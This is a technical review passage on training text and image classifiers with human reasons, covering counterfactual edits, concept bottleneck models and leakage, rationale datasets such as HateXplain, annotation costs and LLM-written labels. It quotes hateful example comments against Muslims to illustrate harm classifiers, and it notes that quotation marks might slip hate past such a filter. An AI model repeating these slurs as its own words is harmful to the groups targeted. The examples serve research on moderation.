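Kaushik and colleagues tested each sentiment model on original reviews and on edited ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the result on originals first. The Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
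| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the number of training texts is the same. For BERT, replacing half of the originals with edits raised accuracy on edited reviews by 9 points and lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points. BERT also had the least room to improve, perhaps because its earlier training on a large body of text had weakened some of the shortcuts.

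The gains on edited reviews are partly misleading, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, and a model could have learned the workers' editing habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Results on other kinds of text are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Training on the mixed set gave better results than training on the same number of originals in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter. However, the mixed set took more labour to produce, because each edit took about five minutes.

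In the inference task, the shortcut is in the hypotheses. The crowd workers who wrote the original dataset left so many cues in them that a model could reach 69.0% accuracy without the premises. Editing the premise reduces this advantage because the same hypothesis now appears with different labels. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 original examples scored 60.2% on the original test set, while one trained on a mixed set of the same size scored 44.0%. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

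Given both sentences, BERT trained on the mixed set scored 64.6% on examples with edited premises, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of originals. Its score on the original test fell by about 4 points. Adding more ordinary data helped less with edited premises. BERT trained on all 500,000 original examples scored 54.3% on them and 90.4% on the original test.

### Automatic editors

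Editing by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Polyjuice (2021) is a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned to rewrite sentences in a requested way, for example by negating them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argued that minimal edits tend to be simplistic, and used a language model to write versions that changed more of the text but still resembled the original. For sentiment classification, training on these versions sometimes worked better than training on human edits.

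Newer methods prompt a large language model to write the edit. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, run the model in a loop:

1. The language model edits a text to fit a target label.
2. A classifier labels the edited text, and the loop stops if it gives the target label.
3. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words with the highest attributions or a written critique.

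With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and written critiques as feedback, the loop changed BERT's prediction for 99.6% of film reviews and 90.0% of news articles, compared with 92.4% and 41.6% for a single prompt.

These figures count changes in a classifier's prediction, which is the right measure for explaining that classifier, but CAD requires a change in the correct label. If a classifier relies on the word "Muslims", replacing it with "Immigrants" in "Muslims are vermin" might flip the prediction, but the comment is just as hateful. Adding the edited comment to the training data as "not hateful" would strengthen the shortcut that the edits are meant to remove.

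Someone therefore has to check the labels, and automatic checks are not reliable enough. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people on edits by five language models. On film reviews, people found that between 42% and 73% of the edits had changed the sentiment, depending on the editing model and the prompting method. Across all the tasks, even the best judges' estimates of the share of edits that changed the label differed from people's by about 23 percentage points on average. Accuracy on ordinary texts poorly predicted how well a model judged edits. Models trained on the dataset in question were usually the best classifiers but were often among the worst judges. The people did not always agree with each other either. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by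 chance.

### Predicting concepts first

An edited pair records that a change matters but doesn't record what the change means. "Vermin" and "neighbours" differ in many ways, and the model has to work out which difference is relevant. Concept labels name it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the names into the model itself, as a composition of two functions:

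ŷ = f(g(x))

The concept predictor g turns an input x into k scores, one for each concept. The label predictor f predicts the label from those scores alone. Developers can convert almost any neural network to this form by resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss that compares those units with the concept labels. Users of the trained model don't need concept labels, because g predicts them.

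Let cᵢ be the true concepts for example i, L_C the concept loss and L_Y the label loss. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

| Training | What it minimizes |
|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) over g and, separately, Σ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ) over f |
| Sequential | The same concept loss over g, then Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over f with g fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)] over f and g together |

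In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, but at test time it receives g's predictions, which contain errors. Sequential training fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to those errors. Joint training also lets g adjust the concepts to suit the label, and when λ, the weight on the concept loss, is near zero, the result is an ordinary network.

On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the error rate was 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts, all three bottleneck models had slightly lower average errors than the ordinary network.

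People can correct the model's concept scores while it is in use. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the bone-spur score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true concept values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. When every concept was corrected, independently trained models benefited most, as one would expect, because their f had learned from true concepts. Corrections made jointly trained models slightly worse when λ was very small.

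### A harm classifier with three concepts

Suppose a harm classifier uses three concepts: whether a comment names a protected group (c₁), whether it demeans that group (c₂), and whether it quotes the demeaning words in order to criticize them (c₃). Let the label predictor be

P(hateful) = σ(4c₁ + 5c₂ − 8c₃ − 6)

With correct concept values, it gives these results:

| Comment | c₁, c₂, c₃ | Score before σ | P(hateful) |
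|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslims are vermin." | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| "My neighbours are Muslims." | 1, 0, 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| "He called Muslims vermin. Shame on him." | 1, 1, 1 | −5 | 0.01 |
| "Drive the Muslims out." | 1, 0, 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

In practice, g produces scores between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives the third comment 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20, because it mostly fails to detect the criticism. The total is 3.92 + 4.75 − 1.60 − 6 = 1.07, so P(hateful) is 0.74 and the classifier wrongly flags the comment. A moderator who sees the three scores can change the last one to 1. The total then falls to −5.33 and the probability to 0.005.

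The fourth comment raises a different problem, because it calls for exclusion and no concept covers that. The input to f is therefore the same as for the comment about neighbours, so no choice of weights can separate the two.

### Concept leakage

Joint training can compensate for the missing concept in an unintended way, by raising the score of another concept. Suppose g learns to give "Drive the Muslims out" a score of 0.45 for "demeans the group". This still counts as "no" if the cut-off is 0.5, so the measured concept accuracy doesn't change. But the total is now 4 + 2.25 − 6 = 0.25, and P(hateful) rises to 0.56. The classifier now labels the comment correctly but displays the wrong explanation. If a moderator then corrects 0.45 to 0, the probability drops back to 0.12 and the classifier no longer labels the comment hateful.

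This is concept leakage, in which the scores carry information that the concepts themselves don't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines it using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A score ĉⱼ for concept cⱼ leaks information about the label Y if I(ĉⱼ; Y) is greater than I(cⱼ; Y). It can also leak information about other concepts. The paper traces leakage to four main causes: an incomplete set of concepts, too little weight on the concept loss, concept representations that can hold too much information, and a label predictor of the wrong form. Its leakage measures strongly predicted how models responded to corrections.

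Leakage occurs even when g never sees the labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69% with sequential training. The score for "is a 4" reflects how much a digit looks like a 4, which varies enough between digits to help f separate odd from even.

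Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the model extra, unlabelled units to capture information that the labelled concepts missed. In a task with three independent concepts, one of them unlabelled, the extra unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the labelled units still leaked information. Removing correlations between the concept representations did not work either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

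Rounding every score to 0 or 1 is more effective. Parisini and colleagues treat models with rounded scores and independent training as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together describe much of the data. Rounding also brings back the original problem, since the 0.45 becomes 0 and the classifier again misses "Drive the Muslims out". Developers can still compare the two versions. If the unrounded scores predict the label much better, the concept list probably needs changing, in this case by adding "calls for exclusion".

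*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is worth having. The proposed model has 22 concept units and 500 free units. During training, an extra loss term measures label errors when the true concept values replace the predicted ones, which encourages f to use the concept units for whatever they can explain. With only 22 of the bird concepts, this model identified the species correctly 73.31% of the time, compared with 47.61% for an independent bottleneck, and corrections still helped. On average, 4.31 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species were also among the independent model's top five.

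This is a good argument for leakage if the aim is an accurate model that people can correct, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep shortcuts out, because 500 free units can encode the background of a photograph as easily as a missing concept. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address it.

Low leakage scores can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, one of which had almost no measured leakage (0.0017) because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image. A standard bottleneck scored 0.0523, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, scored 0.0982. The embedding model's higher score fits the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that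 such vectors tend to amplify leakage.

### Predicting a concept from the wrong part of the input

A concept score can be accurate and free of leakage about the label but still rest on the wrong evidence. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered parts of bird photographs and measured how much the concept scores changed. Covering the part a concept describes changed that concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail covered.

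The model had probably inferred the tail colour from the head and body. This is easy to do because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so anything that reveals the species also reveals the tail colour. A harm classifier with a concept bottleneck could similarly predict "quotes in order to criticize" from the presence of quotation marks. It would then be using a shortcut to predict the concept instead of the label, and anyone could get a hateful comment past the filter by adding quotation marks.

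When Raman and colleagues trained on more combinations of concepts, concept scores depended less on features outside the relevant region. Changing the training method was less successful. On simple drawings of shapes, where the shape on one side gave no information about the shape on the other, they searched for the changes to the irrelevant side that most altered a concept score. Stopping training early, penalizing large weights and training on deliberately altered images all failed to bring the average change below 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, without reducing accuracy.

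The robustness of a bottleneck thus depends on whether the concepts are harder to predict from shortcuts than the label is. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds behind the birds, their bottleneck models lost less accuracy than an ordinary network, but they don't expect just any set of concepts to have this effect.

### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Labelling every concept in every example is expensive, so many developers now use foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to do it. One approach uses CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared space. The concept score is the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "black wings" in that space. Another approach prompts a vision-language model to label each concept as present or absent.

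Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, compared the two kinds of score on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. All 112 concepts described the birds, but a classifier given only the CLIP-based scores could identify the background 72.8% of the time, compared with 53.0% for a model that had learned from human yes-or-no labels. CLIP may have learned to associate water birds with water during its own training, and continuous scores can pass that association on to the classifier.

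Kim and colleagues therefore asked LLaVA, an open model that reads images and text, for yes-or-no answers. It found 92% of the concepts that human labels marked as present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers were correct. It often confused the object with its surroundings, for instance by calling a letter opener wooden because it lay on a wooden table. Kim and colleagues also automated the choice of concepts, dropping any that resembled keywords strongly correlated with the label. This filter can remove background concepts, but it could also remove good ones, because correlation alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a reason.

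The quality of machine labels varies widely between tasks. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) found that the best annotator for the bird photographs, Grounding DINO, reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On computer-drawn shapes, every annotator's precision was below one third. Bad concepts often had little effect on the accuracy of the final prediction. In predicting a celebrity's gender from features such as hair colour, one model with CLIP-based concepts reached an F1 of 0.99, though its concept AUC was only 0.41. With human concept labels, the figures were 0.95 and 0.75.

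Current models probably make fewer labelling mistakes than these older, weaker annotators, but better labels would not remove leakage. On the celebrity task, the model with human labels still scored 0.41 on a leakage scale from 0 to 1.

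## Datasets of human reasons and what they cost

Rationale supervision needs people to supply the reasons, and researchers have published several datasets that include them. In one of the earliest, from Zaidan and colleagues, one team member highlighted an average of eight or nine phrases in each of 1,800 film reviews. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put these reviews and six other datasets into a common format. The largest of the six is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which contains highlights and written explanations for natural language inference.

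Two collections deal with harmful content. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collects highlights for hateful and offensive social media posts. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) had a language model mark the unsafe phrases in chatbot prompts, then used these marks to train a guard model called LEG.

| Dataset | Task | Size | Form of reason | Annotators per item | Share of text marked |
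|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Positive or negative | 1,800 reviews | Highlighted phrases | 1 | 9% |
| ERASER | Seven tasks, including film reviews and e-SNLI | 2,000 to 569,000 items per task | Highlighted words, phrases or sentences | Varies | 1% to 27% |
| e-SNLI | Inference between two sentences | 569,000 pairs | Highlighted words and a written explanation | 1 for training pairs, 3 for the rest | 18% to 27% |
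| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive or normal | 20,148 posts | Highlighted words and phrases | 3 for the label, 2 or 3 for the highlight | 23% |
| CAD film reviews | Positive or negative | 2,440 pairs | Edited review | 2 editors, one version kept | – |
| CAD inference | Inference between two sentences | 9,064 edited pairs | Edited sentence | 3 checkers | – |
| Bird photographs | 200 species | 112 concepts per photograph | Yes-or-no concept labels | One set of labels per species | – |
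| LEG | Safe or unsafe prompt | Three existing datasets | Highlighted words and phrases | GPT-4o-mini, asked twice | – |

The shares in the last column are only roughly comparable. For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues give 27%, Kamp and colleagues 21%, and *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) 18%, probably because they count words and sentences differently. The differences between tasks are much larger. In ERASER's reports of clinical trials, which average 4,761 tokens (words and punctuation marks), the highlights cover 1.3% of the text, so they rule out nearly all of it. A HateXplain post averages 23 tokens, of which annotators marked between five and six if the post was hateful or offensive, so the highlights rule out much less.

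### How HateXplain was collected

Mathew and colleagues took posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. They used a word list merged from three earlier studies to select posts, and dropped duplicates and posts with links, pictures or videos. Selecting by keyword makes abuse easier to find but misses abuse that uses none of the listed words.

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In a pilot, 621 workers labelled 20 posts each, and Mathew and colleagues kept the 253 who did it accurately. In the main round, three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. The majority decided the label. The three workers each chose a different label for 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis.

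Posts whose majority label was hateful or offensive then went to two or three workers, who highlighted the words that could justify the label. These workers were not always the people who had labelled the post.

The resulting dataset contains at least two possible shortcuts. First, about 47% of the Gab posts are hateful but only 8% of the tweets are, so any writing habit peculiar to Gab users helps predict the label. Second, annotators highlight the names of groups. The three most common content words in the hateful highlights are two slurs and "moslems", and a model trained to match the highlights learns to rely on the words that cause false alarms.

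### What annotators mark

What annotators highlight depends on their instructions. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators of film reviews that they did not have to mark everything and could skim the plot summary. DeYoung and colleagues later paid two people to mark all the evidence in a further set of these reviews. In the 50 reviews for which they give a figure, 19% of the text was marked, about twice the share in the training reviews.

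If the two sets of reviews are similar, about half of the evidence in the training reviews is unmarked. This hardly matters for the SVM of Zaidan and colleagues, which only sets minimum weights for marked words. It matters more for the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues if every unmarked word counts as irrelevant, because the penalty then discourages the model from using real evidence. It also undermines any loss that trains the model to be unsure once the marked words are blanked out, since plenty of evidence may remain.

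The size of the marked unit also matters. For the same chatbot prompt, one annotator may mark "kill" and another "kill someone". "Kill" also occurs in harmless questions about stopping a computer program, so training a classifier to rely on single words is closer to giving it a list of banned words. Many of the ERASER datasets instead mark whole sentences, which inevitably include irrelevant words.

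Annotators often know the label before they give reasons for it. The e-SNLI workers saw the label, and *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that workers for CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, had to say why the given answer was the most appropriate one. Such annotators justify the label, and people can justify a label they would not have chosen. In HateXplain, a worker who thought a post merely offensive might have had to highlight the reasons it was hateful.

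### Combining several annotators

Suppose three people highlight the comment "Muslims are vermin. Drive them out." Ana marks only "vermin". Ben marks the whole comment. Chloe marks "vermin" and "Drive them out". A developer could combine their highlights in several ways:

| Rule | Muslims | are | vermin | Drive | them | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union (anyone marked it) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
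| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intersection (everyone marked it) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HateXplain target, τ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| HateXplain target, τ = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The union marks every word, so a gradient penalty on unmarked words has no effect. The intersection treats "Drive them out" as irrelevant, although two of the three annotators gave it as a reason. Only the majority vote produces the target one would probably want here, and it would have failed if Chloe had also marked "Muslims".

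The last two rows follow the method of Mathew and colleagues, who needed targets for attention weights. If aᵢ is the average for word i, its target is

exp(aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours the words that most people marked. At τ = 1, "Muslims" gets a weight of 0.12, not far below the 0.17 that every word would get if nobody had marked anything. At τ = 0.2, "vermin" gets five times the weight of "Drive". Mathew and colleagues chose τ on validation data. Kamp and colleagues needed yes-or-no targets, so they made one version of HateXplain with the union and another with the intersection.

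### Why harmless posts have no highlights

Annotators can mark the part of a post that makes it hateful, but a harmless post usually has no phrase to mark, since it is labeled harmless because nothing in it is hateful. Film reviews are different, because praise is as easy to find as criticism.

Mathew and colleagues set the attention target for harmless posts by giving every word an equal share. In "I am a gay man", each word gets 0.20. This discourages a model from concentrating on "gay", but a weight of 0.20 is enough for the model to keep using the word. Islam and Surdeanu avoid this problem by training their model to label each word separately as safe or unsafe. The targets then don't have to add up to 1, so every word of "How to kill a computer process?" can have the target "safe".

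Neutral pairs in e-SNLI, in which the first sentence (the premise) neither implies nor contradicts the second (the hypothesis), present a similar problem. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, reports that workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis of these pairs, so that they would not confuse the two sentences. But the hypotheses contain the shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues note, for example, that "friends" and "old" are very common in neutral hypotheses. A model trained on these highlights learns to look for evidence in the sentence most likely to contain a shortcut.

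### How well annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues report Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85 for the highlights in six of their datasets, with 0.71 for the film reviews and 0.74 for e-SNLI. For three datasets, including those two, they compare each person with a majority vote that includes that person's own vote, which makes the figures too high.

Zaidan and colleagues compared annotators on reviews where they agreed about the label. One paid student marked about 5 phrases per review and another about 10. The second student marked at least part of 70% of the first one's phrases, but the first marked at least part of only 42% of the second one's. Much of the disagreement was thus about how much to mark. Between 76% and 91% of each person's phrases overlapped with those of at least one of three other annotators.

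In a few cases, two annotators highlighted the same words to support opposite labels, so combining their highlights would wrongly suggest firm agreement. For example, one annotator used "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" to support a positive label, and another used part of it to support a negative one.

When two people edit the same review to reverse its sentiment, they agree less on what to change if the review is long. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, the two editors overlapped on 42% of the changed positions in the shortest reviews but only 16% in the longest, because there are more ways to reverse a long review.

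People agree less about whether a post is hateful. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, is 0.46 for HateXplain. Mathew and colleagues say this is much higher than in other hate speech datasets. The highlights are uncertain too, because they mark the reasons for a label that is itself in doubt.

### Time and pay

The published figures cover quite different tasks:

| Work | Time per item | Pay |
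|---|---|---|
| Label a film review | 0.5 to 1.7 minutes | – |
| Label a film review and highlight it | 1.6 to 4.5 times as long | – |
| Mark all the evidence in a film review | 5 minutes | $8.50 an hour |
| Mark all the evidence in a Wikipedia article | 21 minutes | $1.50 |
| Mark all the evidence in a clinical-trial report (medical professionals) | 31 minutes | $13 |
| Judge whether a web page is relevant to a search | 27 seconds | $0.05 |
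| Judge a web page and paste in a supporting passage | 29 seconds | $0.05 |
| Edit a film review | 5 minutes | $0.65 |
| Edit an inference sentence | 4 minutes | $0.65 |
| Check an edited inference pair | – | $0.15 |

The first two rows come from the time study by Zaidan and colleagues. Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of their four annotators. The fourth, who was the fastest at plain labelling, took 4.5 times as long with highlights. Zaidan and colleagues expected the extra time to be smaller on most other tasks, because a long review needs many highlighted phrases to support a single yes-or-no label.

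The web-page figures, from *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), seem to show that giving reasons takes almost no extra time, but they describe workers who had done at least 20 of the tasks. These workers were 8% of the workforce and produced about half of the judgements, and even they were slower at giving reasons in their early tasks. Workers also had to read the page anyway to reach a decision, and then only had to copy one passage of two or three sentences, which is less work than marking eight phrases.

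McDonnell and colleagues found that asking workers for reasons improved their labels, a benefit that doesn't depend on training with the reasons. When workers had to supply a passage, the accuracy of a single yes-or-no judgement rose from 65% to 80%, and agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79. Three workers giving reasons came close to 90% accuracy, while five workers without reasons reached 86%. At the speeds in the table, the three need 87 seconds of work in total and the five need 135. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) make the same case at greater length in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*. These results are a strong argument for collecting reasons, though none of the studies involved judging hate speech, where careful people may still disagree.

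Edits are the most expensive form. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on theirs, paying $0.65 for five minutes of work, or only $7.80 an hour. Experts can be faster, though their time costs more. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) cite a project in which researchers wrote their own edits and needed one to three minutes per edit for most datasets.

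The cost of concept labels is harder to estimate. At an assumed two seconds per concept, labelling the 112 concepts for one bird photograph would take almost four minutes. Labelling each of the 200 species once would take 22,400 judgements, however many photographs there were. Comments don't fall into groups that can share labels in this way, so a harm classifier needs concept labels for every comment, though it may need far fewer concepts.

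### What $1,000 buys

These times allow a rough comparison, under the following assumptions:

- Annotators earn $10 an hour, so $1,000 pays for 100 hours. There are no platform fees, pilots or rejected items.
- A film review takes 1 minute to label, 2 minutes to label and highlight, and 5 minutes to edit. The reviews in the editing study were shorter than those in the time study, so this flatters edits.
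- A social media post takes 27 seconds to label and 29 seconds to label and highlight, like the web pages, and 4 minutes to edit, like the inference sentences. Nobody measured these times on posts.
- Each edit starts from an original that someone also has to label.
- In the last row, three people label each post and, where needed, highlight it. For edits, three people label the original, one edits it, and three check the new label, at 27 seconds per check.

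| | Plain labels | Labels and highlights | Original and edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one annotator | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts, one annotator | 13,300 | 12,400 | 1,350 |
| Posts, three annotators | 4,400 | 4,100 | 900 |

The middle column is the least certain. If highlighting doubles the annotation time for posts, as it did for most of the film-review annotators, the 4,100 in the last row falls to 2,200. A developer can spend less by highlighting only some of the examples. Zaidan and colleagues got most of their gain from highlights on half of the reviews.

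In the last row, edits are worth buying only if training on 900 pairs, or 1,800 texts, improves a model more than training on 4,400 ordinary social media posts, which already exist and only need labels. Edits compare better in natural language inference, where people have to write every new example by hand. Huang and colleagues assume that writing an example takes about as long as editing one, so a developer gives up only one new example for each edit.

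### Costs special to harmful content

Annotators have to read hate speech to label it, then read it again to highlight the reasons for their label. HateXplain contains 11,415 posts labelled hateful or offensive. Each post received three labels, which required 34,245 readings in total, and two or three highlights, which required another 22,830 to 34,245. For each highlight, the worker had to pick out the worst words. Mathew and colleagues warned workers about the content before they began, which let them decline the work but did not protect those who accepted it.

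Editing "Muslims are vermin" into something harmless is unpleasant but tolerable work, whereas the reverse edit means paying someone to write hate speech. If a developer collected only edits that made posts harmless, every edited text would have the label "not hateful". A classifier could then use signs of editing as a shortcut, since BERT could often distinguish edited film reviews from original ones.

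Communities also disagree about what is hateful. Mathew and colleagues point out that African Americans use one variant of a racial slur in everyday online conversation, and that rap lyrics often contain words that are insults elsewhere. Three workers chosen without regard to background may include nobody who knows this. If two of them call such a post offensive, the majority vote discards the third opinion, and the dataset records the highlighted slur as the reason. Averaging the highlights does not help, because the disagreement was about the label. Excluding posts that all three workers labeled differently (4.6% of HateXplain) also removes some of the cases where communities disagree most.

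Policies change after annotation ends. Islam and Surdeanu note that what counts as a safe prompt depends on culture, law and an organization's own rules. Suppose a platform starts banning calls for exclusion. Posts like "Drive the Muslims out" now need new labels, and they have no highlights because they used to count as harmless. Someone has to reread the harmless posts to find them. Concept labels stay usable for longer. If "calls for exclusion" was already on the list of concepts, developers only have to recompute the labels and refit the small model that turns concepts into a verdict. Otherwise, they also have to reread the posts.

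A model can sometimes apply a new rule without training examples for it. Islam and Surdeanu removed four kinds of unsafe prompt from LEG's training data and tested the model on them. F1 hardly changed for violence, fraud and disinformation, but fell from 87 to 62 for copyright violations. Prompts about violence and fraud probably resemble other unsafe prompts, while a request for copyrighted text looks like an ordinary request for text.

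### Language models as annotators

A language model can do this work for a small fraction of the price and, as far as anyone knows, without being harmed by the content, but its highlights may not be good enough.

For LEG, Islam and Surdeanu started from three datasets of chatbot prompts that already had labels: AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. They worried that a language model tends to accept whatever a question presupposes, and used this tendency as a test:

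1. Ask GPT-4o-mini why the prompt is considered safe, and which words make it so.
2. Ask in a separate query why the same prompt is considered unsafe, and which words make it so.
3. Keep the highlights only if both answers agree with the existing label, which means that the model has rejected the false presupposition.
4. Keep only the words that appear in both answers.

For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the first answer listed "hack into" and "steal personal data". The second listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The final highlight was "hack" and "steal personal data".

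The procedure produced highlights for 66% of the prompts in AEGIS2.0, 67% in WildGuardMix and 86% in ToxicChat. For the rest, GPT-4o-mini's answers contradicted each other or the existing label. These prompts probably include many of the ambiguous ones, where a reason would be most useful. Consistent highlights can also be wrong, since a model may mistakenly treat a word as dangerous in both answers.

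Islam and Surdeanu had one human expert mark the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset. Cohen's kappa between the expert and GPT-4o-mini was 0.54 for AEGIS2.0, 0.55 for WildGuardMix and 0.44 for ToxicChat. Most of the disagreement was about where a phrase begins and ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". These differences matter because the extra word is often the context that separates a threat from a harmless use. With only one expert, we also can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the expert more than GPT-4o-mini did.

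A common alternative is a jury of language models. Islam and Surdeanu asked three open models to mark unsafe words and kept only the words that all three chose. They trained LEG on these highlights and on those from their own method, then compared its output with the expert's highlights. For the larger version of LEG, F1 was 66 with their own method and 52 with the jury on AEGIS2.0, 58 and 41 on WildGuardMix, and 50 and 27 on ToxicChat. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because the jurors were small models with seven or eight billion parameters and requiring unanimity produces the shortest possible highlights. Stronger models voting by majority might have done much better.

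Replacing human concept labels with machine labels can reduce a model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on photographs in which the background usually matched the kind of bird. Average accuracy was 98.4% with human labels and 83.8% with labels from LLaVA. The drop was smaller on the group of photographs where each model did worst, from 85.0% to 80.8%.

Newer models would probably write better annotations than GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA, but old annotations stay in use. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained a newer and much larger guard model on the LEG highlights, so the model learned from GPT-4o-mini which phrases count as evidence.

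## Theory of when human reasons should help

Whether annotations are worth paying for depends on how they change what a model learns. Researchers have worked out this effect exactly for very simple models, under assumptions that real annotations often violate.

### Noisy evidence makes shortcuts attractive

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a linear model with one piece of evidence, x₁, and one shortcut, x₂. A background factor z influences both:

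x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent random noise, and the label y is a number. In film reviews, x₁ might be the words of praise or blame, x₂ the word "horror", and z the film's genre. The shortcut x₂ predicts y only because z affects both.

Suppose a, b, c and all the variances equal 1. Least squares, which minimizes the average squared error, then gives the evidence a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. But if the learner sees x₁ only through measurement noise of variance s, the weights become 3/(3 + 2s) and s/(3 + 2s):

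| Noise on the evidence (s) | Weight of evidence | Weight of shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Noise on the shortcut has the opposite effect. Starting from the second row, adding noise of variance 5 to x₂ changes the weights to 0.65 and 0.05.

Words have no measurement error, but a network trained on limited data represents things like sarcasm imperfectly, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that this imperfection acts like noise. If an editor changes x₁ and nothing else, the edit breaks the link between x₁ and z. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label, so the classifier gives it no weight, even if x₁ is noisy.

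The causation may also run the other way, since a reviewer's opinion determines what they write. In that version of the model, the shortcut gets some weight even without measurement noise. If all the constants are 1, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125. Kaushik and colleagues admit that applying these equations to real text is speculative.

### Scrambling the marked words

The analysis makes a prediction that one can test on text. If the words people mark behave like x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a model rely more on shortcuts and hurt its performance most on text from other sources. Replacing the unmarked words instead should do less harm on that text, and might even help.

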